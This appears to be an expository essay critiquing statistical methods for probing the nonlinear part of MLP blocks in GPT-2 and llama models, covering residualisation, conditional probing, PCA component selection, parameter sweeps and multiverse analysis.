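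*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that residualising the features is crucial, while residualising the target is optional. But a probe of δ often residualises the target and leaves the polynomial features as they are.

The earlier example of y = x² shows how much this can reduce the variance explained by the second model. When x has mean 3 and variance 1, the best line explains 95% of the variance of y, and the remainder is δ = (x − 3)² − 1. A joint regression on x and x² fits y perfectly. But a second model with x² as its only feature explains 5% of the variance of δ, because x² is almost a straight line over this range and δ has no linear part. Residualising x² on x first turns it into δ, and the second model then explains all of the variance.

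Adding x to the second model's features works equally well, since the model can then form x² − 6x + 8, which equals δ. Subtracting the mean of x before squaring also works in this example, but centring doesn't work for every polynomial. If x is centred and normally distributed, it is still strongly correlated with x³, so a cubic term alone would explain only 40% of the remainder when it should explain all of it.

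With ordinary least squares, leaving the features unresidualised can only lower the training score. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that the theorem is pure linear algebra, so it requires no assumptions about how the data arose. It does require unpenalised fits on the same rows. A ridge penalty on every term breaks the theorem's equality because it also shrinks the linear terms, which the second model needs to cancel the linear part of its polynomials. If the score falls as the penalty α rises, the drop may therefore partly reflect the loss of this cancellation rather than suppressed curvature.

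PCA causes a similar mismatch because the first fit uses all 768 inputs, but the second model's linear terms cover only the k components that PCA keeps. If a polynomial feature has a linear relationship with a discarded component, the second model can't cancel that relationship. The remedy is to residualise every polynomial feature on all 768 inputs, using the training rows, before applying ridge. This gives the same polynomial coefficients as a joint ridge regression that leaves the linear terms unpenalised.

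Whipp's design has the same weakness in principle, because it freezes the linear map while training the products. The published parameter counts suggest that the weighted sums inside the products have no constant offsets, so the products can't centre their inputs. The effect seems small in at least one block, the second of llama-160m, where the products added 0.078 with the linear map frozen and 0.073 in a separate run that doesn't appear to have frozen it.

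### Giving the baseline to the probe

For label probes there is an alternative that avoids subtraction altogether. In conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*, the analyst trains one probe on a baseline B together with the representation R, trains another on the baseline alone, and takes the difference:

performance(B and R) − performance(B)

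The more common method, called baselined probing, compares a probe on the representation R alone with a probe on the baseline B alone. This penalises a representation for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. It would score below word identity under baselined probing, since most words are unambiguous, while conditional probing would measure the information it adds to word identity.

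Hewitt and colleagues used each model's input layer as the baseline and measured the results in bits. For part of speech in ELMo, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from losing information that the input layer already held. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information that the input layer lacks also persisted into deeper layers than baselined probing had suggested. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

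Conditional probing would also have avoided the boosted-tree problem. If both probes receive a molecule's composition as input, both can predict its average atomic mass almost perfectly. The difference in their performance is then close to zero however flexible the probes are, because a nonlinear probe does not improve by reconstructing a variable that is already in its input.

For an MLP block, B would be the block's input x and R its output y. Because x determines y, an unlimited probe could compute y from x, so giving it y as well would not help. Hewitt and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of probes, such as all linear ones. A linear probe on x and y together measures what the block has made linearly readable that was not linearly readable in x. Since δ is y minus a linear function of x, an unpenalised linear probe performs identically whether it receives x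 and y or x and δ, so the analyst doesn't need to compute δ.

With a ridge penalty, the two versions can differ because y and δ have different scales. The joint probe also has twice as many inputs as the baseline probe and can overfit more, so a fair comparison requires tuning the penalty separately for each probe.

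## What does stability across the sweep establish, and what does it leave open?

Balogh ran the sweep to show that the polynomials' failure at Layer 9 of GPT-2 small doesn't come from the choice of k and α. In the paper's conclusion, Balogh makes the much stronger claim that "no smooth structure emerges in the nonlinear residual". Getting from the first claim to the second requires several assumptions, and the sweep tests only some of them.

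### From sixteen scores to a claim about the block

Each claim in this table is stronger than the one above it and needs extra support:

| Claim about Layer 9 | What it needs beyond the claim above |
|---|---|
| None of the sixteen settings scores above 0.043 | Correct code and proper held-out scoring |
| No choice of k and α would give this type of cubic a high score | A grid that contains the best penalty for each k and runs up to all 768 components |
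| No low-degree polynomial predicts much of δ | Cross terms, other degrees, an accurate linear fit, enough tokens, and scores on the whole of δ |
| δ has no smooth structure | A reason to think that smooth structure would show up as a low-degree polynomial |

The sweep is good evidence that another ridge penalty α wouldn't improve the scores at the tested values of k, the number of PCA components. The scores barely differ between α = 0.1 and α = 1, and they fall at stronger penalties. The evidence on k is much weaker, because a score that is flat up to 100 components could still rise somewhere in the remaining 668. Whether the claim extends to low-degree polynomials in general depends mainly on whether the cubics had cross terms.

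The final claim is false if we take "smooth" literally, because GELU can be differentiated any number of times and so every MLP block in GPT-2 is smooth. Balogh presumably means that δ doesn't follow a simple curve, but low-degree polynomials are only one kind of simple curve. Suppose δ were sin(5t), where t is one of the retained components, rescaled to a standard normal. This wave completes about three cycles over the range that contains 95% of tokens. The best degree-7 polynomial in t explains less than 0.01% of its variance, whatever the values of k and α, though a regression on sines would fit it perfectly. There is no particular reason to expect sine waves in GPT-2, but the example shows that a claim about smoothness needs evidence beyond the polynomial fits. Balogh's observations of individual neurons are such evidence, with the weaknesses already described.

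None of this makes the sweep pointless. Suppose that, before seeing it, a reader gives three explanations of the low score these probabilities:

| Explanation | Before the sweep | Chance of a low, flat grid | After a low, flat grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of k and α within the tested range | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Another flaw, such as missing cross terms or discarded directions | 40% | 100% | 56% |
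| δ has no low-degree polynomial form | 30% | 100% | 42% |

The sweep takes very little effort and nearly rules out a poor choice of settings as the explanation. It is worth running because almost any reader would raise that objection. But the odds between the other two explanations are still 4 to 3, since both predict the same results across the grid.

### Stable high scores

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If a cubic reaches an R² of 0.5 on documents not used to fit it or choose the settings, then some cubic predicts half the variance in δ on that kind of text. Low scores at other values of k and α wouldn't change this. A low score is directly about only the fits the analyst tried, so it isn't enough to show that polynomials fail, which is a claim about untried fits too.

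For a positive result, a sweep is mainly useful for showing that the analyst didn't report one lucky cell. It doesn't rule out leakage or leftover linear signal, which can raise the score in every cell.

A high score doesn't show that the block computes a polynomial. A quadratic can capture 94% of a GELU neuron's nonlinear part, although the neuron doesn't square anything. The two functions can differ widely on unusual inputs. At an input of −5, GELU returns almost exactly 0, while the best quadratic for standard normal inputs gives 2.9. A stable high score on Wikipedia articles would therefore justify using the polynomial as a summary of the block on similar text, but the polynomial could fail badly on code or on a rare token.

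### Signal outside the retained components

A sweep can stay flat at zero even when δ is a simple nonlinear function of the input. Suppose δ is the product of the input's 150th and 151st principal components, z₁₅₀z₁₅₁, and all the components are independent with mean zero. Given the first 100 components, the expected value of this product is zero for every token, so no function of those 100 components can do better than predicting the mean, whether it is a cubic, a degree-7 polynomial or a large neural network. Every cell with k up to 100 therefore scores zero, or slightly less if it overfits. At k = 151, a quadratic with cross terms would fit δ perfectly.

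A small change to the example reproduces Balogh's scores, which are near 0.04 rather than zero. If 4% of δ's variance comes from curvature in the first ten components and the rest from products of components beyond the hundredth, the score will be about 0.04 at every k on the grid.

The signal doesn't have to be concentrated in a few components, either. Suppose δ is a quadratic in which every square and every product of two components contributes the same variance. A fit that keeps k of the 768 components can then explain at most

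k(k + 1) / (768 × 769)

of that variance, even with unlimited data:

| k | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 1.00 |

Between k = 10 and k = 100, the limit rises by less than 0.02, the absolute tolerance suggested earlier. An analyst who stopped at k = 100 would report a stable failure, even though a quadratic fits the function exactly.

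Statisticians have known about the linear version of this problem for decades. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, criticised the spreading belief that components with small variance rarely matter for prediction, and gave four examples to the contrary:

| Target | Number of predictors | Useful low-variance components |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineering outcome | 9 | The eighth, with 0.06% of the variance |
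| Onset date of the monsoon | 10 | The tenth, with under 1% |
| An economic outcome | 6 | The fourth and fifth, with 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | The last, with 0.4% |

In the Cardiff example, the principal component with the least variance was by far the best predictor of cloud height, and there is a physical reason for this. Cloud height depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dew point. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so most of the variance is in their sum and very little is in their difference. An MLP neuron that responds when two normally matched features disagree would depend on a low-variance direction for the same reason.

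Jolliffe suspected that such cases are "rather common in practice", but four chosen examples can't show how common they are. The examples also involve linear relationships and at most ten predictors. They make the counterexample plausible for GPT-2 but don't show that it applies there.

Some evidence from GPT-2 counts against the simplest version. Whipp's probe takes all 768 coordinates as input, with no PCA, so one of its sixteen products could represent z₁₅₀z₁₅₁ exactly. At the block that Balogh calls Layer 9, the sixteen products together explain only about 1% of δ. Whipp also compared an ordinary two-layer network with one that has product terms in both layers. The product terms raised R² by at most 0.003 in the four blocks tested, two in GPT-2 and two in llama-160m.

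A single dominant product at Layer 9 therefore looks unlikely, though training could have missed one, because gradient-based training can be slow to find a signal along low-variance directions. The evenly spread quadratic in the table also remains possible, because sixteen products can't represent a sum of hundreds of them.

The obvious test is to extend the sweep to k = 768. Another is to use supervised reduction, which chooses directions by their relation to δ instead of their variance. Jolliffe points out that analysts originally did this in PCA regression, keeping the components most strongly associated with the target. But ordinary correlation cannot select directions for δ, because the linear fit has already removed it.

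The analyst has to look for quadratic association instead. One method, which statisticians call principal Hessian directions, standardises the components and computes, for one coordinate of δ, the matrix

M = average over tokens of δ · zzᵀ

It then keeps the eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. If δ = z₁₅₀z₁₅₁, the two entries of M that pair the 150th component with the 151st average 1, and all the others average 0. The leading eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of those two components, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1. With 70,000 tokens and normally distributed components, chance alone produces eigenvalues of only about 0.2, so these two would stand out clearly.

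The method misses a δ with no quadratic part, such as a pure cubic, and a few outlier tokens could dominate the average. It also uses the target, so the analyst must compute M on the training rows alone.

### What 95% of the variance leaves out

Fifty PCA components retain over 95% of the input variance in GPT-2 small but far less in GPT-2 Medium. When Balogh compressed 15,000 tokens from the larger model before clustering them, 50 components retained 61% of the variance at layer 1, 37% at layer 12 and 56% at layer 23. GPT-2 Medium's greater width is unlikely to be the cause, because 50 components make up 4.9% of its directions, not much less than the 6.5% in GPT-2 small.

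Outlier features could explain the gap, though neither paper tests this. Delisle and Tan found that a single component held 97% of the variance in the residual stream at GPT-2's middle layer. If Balogh's inputs were similar, one component would meet the 95% mark, and we could learn almost nothing from that figure about the other 49. Suppose the first component holds 95% of the variance and the other 767 share the remaining 5% equally. Keeping 50 components then retains 95.3% of the total variance but discards 94% of the variance outside the first component.

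Normalisation is another possible explanation, also unverified. Layer normalisation evens out the size of the token vectors, so PCA on normalised inputs would probably need more components to reach 95%. However, Balogh describes both analyses as using the residual stream before the MLP block, which suggests that neither used normalised vectors, although the clustering may have reused the normalised inputs from the compression paper's linear fits. Standardising each coordinate before PCA would have a similar effect. Balogh standardised the activations when training the gates that choose between the full block and the linear map, but doesn't say whether they were also standardised for the clustering.

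An analyst could check these explanations by computing the retained variance at k = 50 for both models, with raw and normalised inputs, and with and without the first token of each sequence. Until someone does, the 95% figure is weak evidence that PCA kept most of what the block uses. The GPT-2 Medium figures also show that k = 50 doesn't transfer between models. A sweep on GPT-2 Medium over the same four values of k might discard more than half the variance in most cells.

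### Variation from seeds, folds and corpora

A result can be stable across k and α and still change a good deal with the data. Whipp measured how much several scores varied when something other than k or α changed. The last row of the table adds Balogh's sweep for comparison.

| What changes | Score | Typical variation | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | R² of trained replacement layers | 0.001 or less | 0.002 |
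| Part of the text held out | Linear share | Standard deviation of 0.024 | 0.062 |
| Corpus | Linear share | Mean shift of 0.03 to 0.07 | About 0.20 |
| k and α | Share of δ that a cubic explains | | 0.015 (full range) |

The scores are on different scales, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. A cubic that explains 4% of δ might well vary by less than 0.02 between corpora because its score is already so low. The comparison does suggest which checks are demanding. Whipp warns that the tiny variation between seeds shows only that training converges to the same fit, since a new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples but not the activations or the split. A sweep over k and α changes the fit more than a new seed does, but it too normally reuses the same tokens.

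Whipp's three analyses of GPT-2's block 10 put its linear share at 0.67, 0.74 and 0.43, and this disagreement also affects how we interpret a probe of the remainder, δ. If a cubic explained 10% of δ's variance at that block, it would account for 3.3%, 2.6% or 5.7% of the output variance, depending on which linear share we used. A separate sweep within each analysis could look flat and still not reveal this difference.

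In the compression paper, one pattern held across layers and models but not across texts. For each token, Balogh measured how much the model's loss rose when the linear map replaced the MLP block. A gate trained to predict this increase seemed to separate function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. The correlation between the gate's direction and function words ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 in absolute value across the layers of GPT-2 Medium and reached 0.70 in other models.

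Balogh then tested on new text whether particular words consistently need the full block. At layer 12, 221 words and word pieces appeared at least ten times and had an average loss increase above 0.05 under the linear map, which suggested that they needed the full block. Of the 149 that Balogh could check in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 were still above that level, and for 40 the linear map did better than the full block. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.04, and on a collection of fiction it was −0.06. Balogh concluded that the need for nonlinearity depends on context rather than on the word, and recommended that interpretability researchers routinely test such claims on a second corpus. The polynomial sweep at layer 9 used only WikiText-103, so its results haven't been tested that way.

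### Stable scores and the model's behaviour

A close fit to a block's output can still damage the model, as the first block of llama-160m showed, and Whipp also found the reverse:

| Block | Linear share | Perplexity of the intact model | Rise when the linear map replaces the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 41 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 64 | 2.6 |
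| TinyLlama-1.1B, two blocks | 0.04 to 0.07 | 20 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

In TinyLlama, the linear map captures almost none of the variance, yet perplexity rises by only 15% to 26%. Fitting with too few tokens may partly explain why the map captures so little, but the contrast would remain after correcting for this.

The divergence persists when the corpus changes. On *Moby-Dick*, llama-160m's first block had a linear share of 0.95 and an increase in perplexity of 72. Both numbers are stable, but the high linear share suggests that a linear map approximates the block well, while the large increase in perplexity suggests that the map misses something the model needs.

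Small gains in R² can have large effects on perplexity, which matters when interpreting a probe of δ. In llama-160m's block 3, the linear map leaves only 2% of the variance unexplained, so adding products of inputs can raise R² by at most 0.02. Yet when the map replaces the block, adding those products reduces the rise in perplexity from 40 points to 12. This benefit was concentrated in early blocks and close to zero from block 4 onwards, so it may not occur at Layer 9 of GPT-2. Still, a cubic that reliably explains 4% of the variance in δ may or may not be capturing something that affects the model's predictions. An analyst could test this by adding the cubic's prediction to the linear map, inserting the sum into the running model, and measuring perplexity at several values of k and α. Balogh ran an experiment of this kind only for paragraph breaks at Layer 11.

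### Sixteen cells are not sixteen confirmations

Psychologists call running one analysis under every reasonable combination of choices a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed the method and applied it to a published study, which had reported that the link between women's fertility and their religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues listed reasonable alternatives for five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. These gave 120 consistent combinations, and the result was statistically significant in only 7 of them.

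In that case the multiverse analysis showed that the result was fragile. Agreement across all 120 analyses would have been harder to interpret, because they all used data from the same 275 women. A chance pattern in that sample could have appeared in most of the analyses.

Balogh's sixteen cells overlap even more. They share the same activations, linear map and code, and presumably the same split and type of polynomial. A mistake in any of these would affect all sixteen. If the sampling errors of any two cells had a correlation of 0.95, for example, averaging all sixteen would reduce the error only as much as averaging about 1.05 independent results. A rerun on new documents would add more evidence than testing another sixteen settings on the old ones.

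Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn that this kind of dependence can make a conclusion look more certain than it is. They draw on earlier work that found readers of multiverse plots may take the most frequent result to be the most probable. The alternative is to treat any result from a justified analysis as possible, even if it occurs only once. A single high score from a sound analysis would then refute the claim that polynomials fail, however many low scores surrounded it.

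Rohrer and colleagues also distinguish between using a multiverse to criticise a study and using one to persuade readers that a conclusion is right. Balogh's sweep does the second, and how persuasive it is depends on whether readers agree about which choices to vary. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology, each with its own multiverse. One team concluded that the association was small, while the other found a substantial negative association for girls and social media. The first team's many analyses hadn't persuaded the second, who objected to the choices behind them. Likewise, a reader who suspects that Balogh's cubics lacked cross terms has no reason to change their mind after seeing sixteen cubics of the same type.

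Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, observe that researchers' analytical choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. This applies to k = 50 and α = 1, and also to the choices that the sweep held fixed, including the polynomial terms, the number of δ components and the selection of tokens. Varying these would test the conclusion more severely, as long as every analysis still addressed the same question. For example, a fit to the 10% of tokens with the longest δ addresses a different question from a fit to all tokens, so the two belong in separate grids.

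### One neuron, two firing rates

Balogh's work on neuron 2123 shows how a result can pass a robustness check and still depend on a choice the check didn't vary. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* counts a neuron as firing when its GELU output exceeds 0.1, and by that definition neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens. As Balogh raised the threshold from 0.01 to 1.0, the firing rate fell gradually from 13.1% to 6.2%. At every threshold, the neuron fired less often as more of the seven consensus neurons fired, so Balogh concluded that the pattern doesn't depend on the threshold.

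In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh keeps the threshold of 0.1 but applies it to the absolute value of the output. By this criterion, the neuron counts as firing on 70.9% of tokens. A neuron that fires on most tokens can hardly signal an exception, so the paper treats only outputs above 1.0 as exception signals.

The jump at 0.1 could be due to the use of absolute values. GELU's output is below −0.1 when the input is between about −1.5 and −0.25, so the two rates are consistent if some 60% of tokens put the neuron in that range. But *Darkness Visible* also reports that the larger cluster of the neuron's activations is near 0.3 in magnitude. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so if 0.3 refers to the output, those activations must be positive, and the earlier definition would have counted those tokens too.

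The two papers also disagree about how often the neuron's output exceeds 1.0. *Darkness Visible* reports 11.3% of tokens, while the earlier paper reports 6.2% at that threshold and 11.3% at 0.1. Using absolute values can't explain this difference, because no negative output is large enough to matter at 1.0, so both definitions should give the same rate on the same text. Both papers use about 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, so ordinary sampling error is an unlikely cause. The papers may have used different articles, their code may differ, or one of them may have reported the figure for the wrong threshold.

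Both papers report that their findings are robust to the threshold. That may be true of the overall pattern, but varying the threshold within each paper could not have revealed the mismatch between them.
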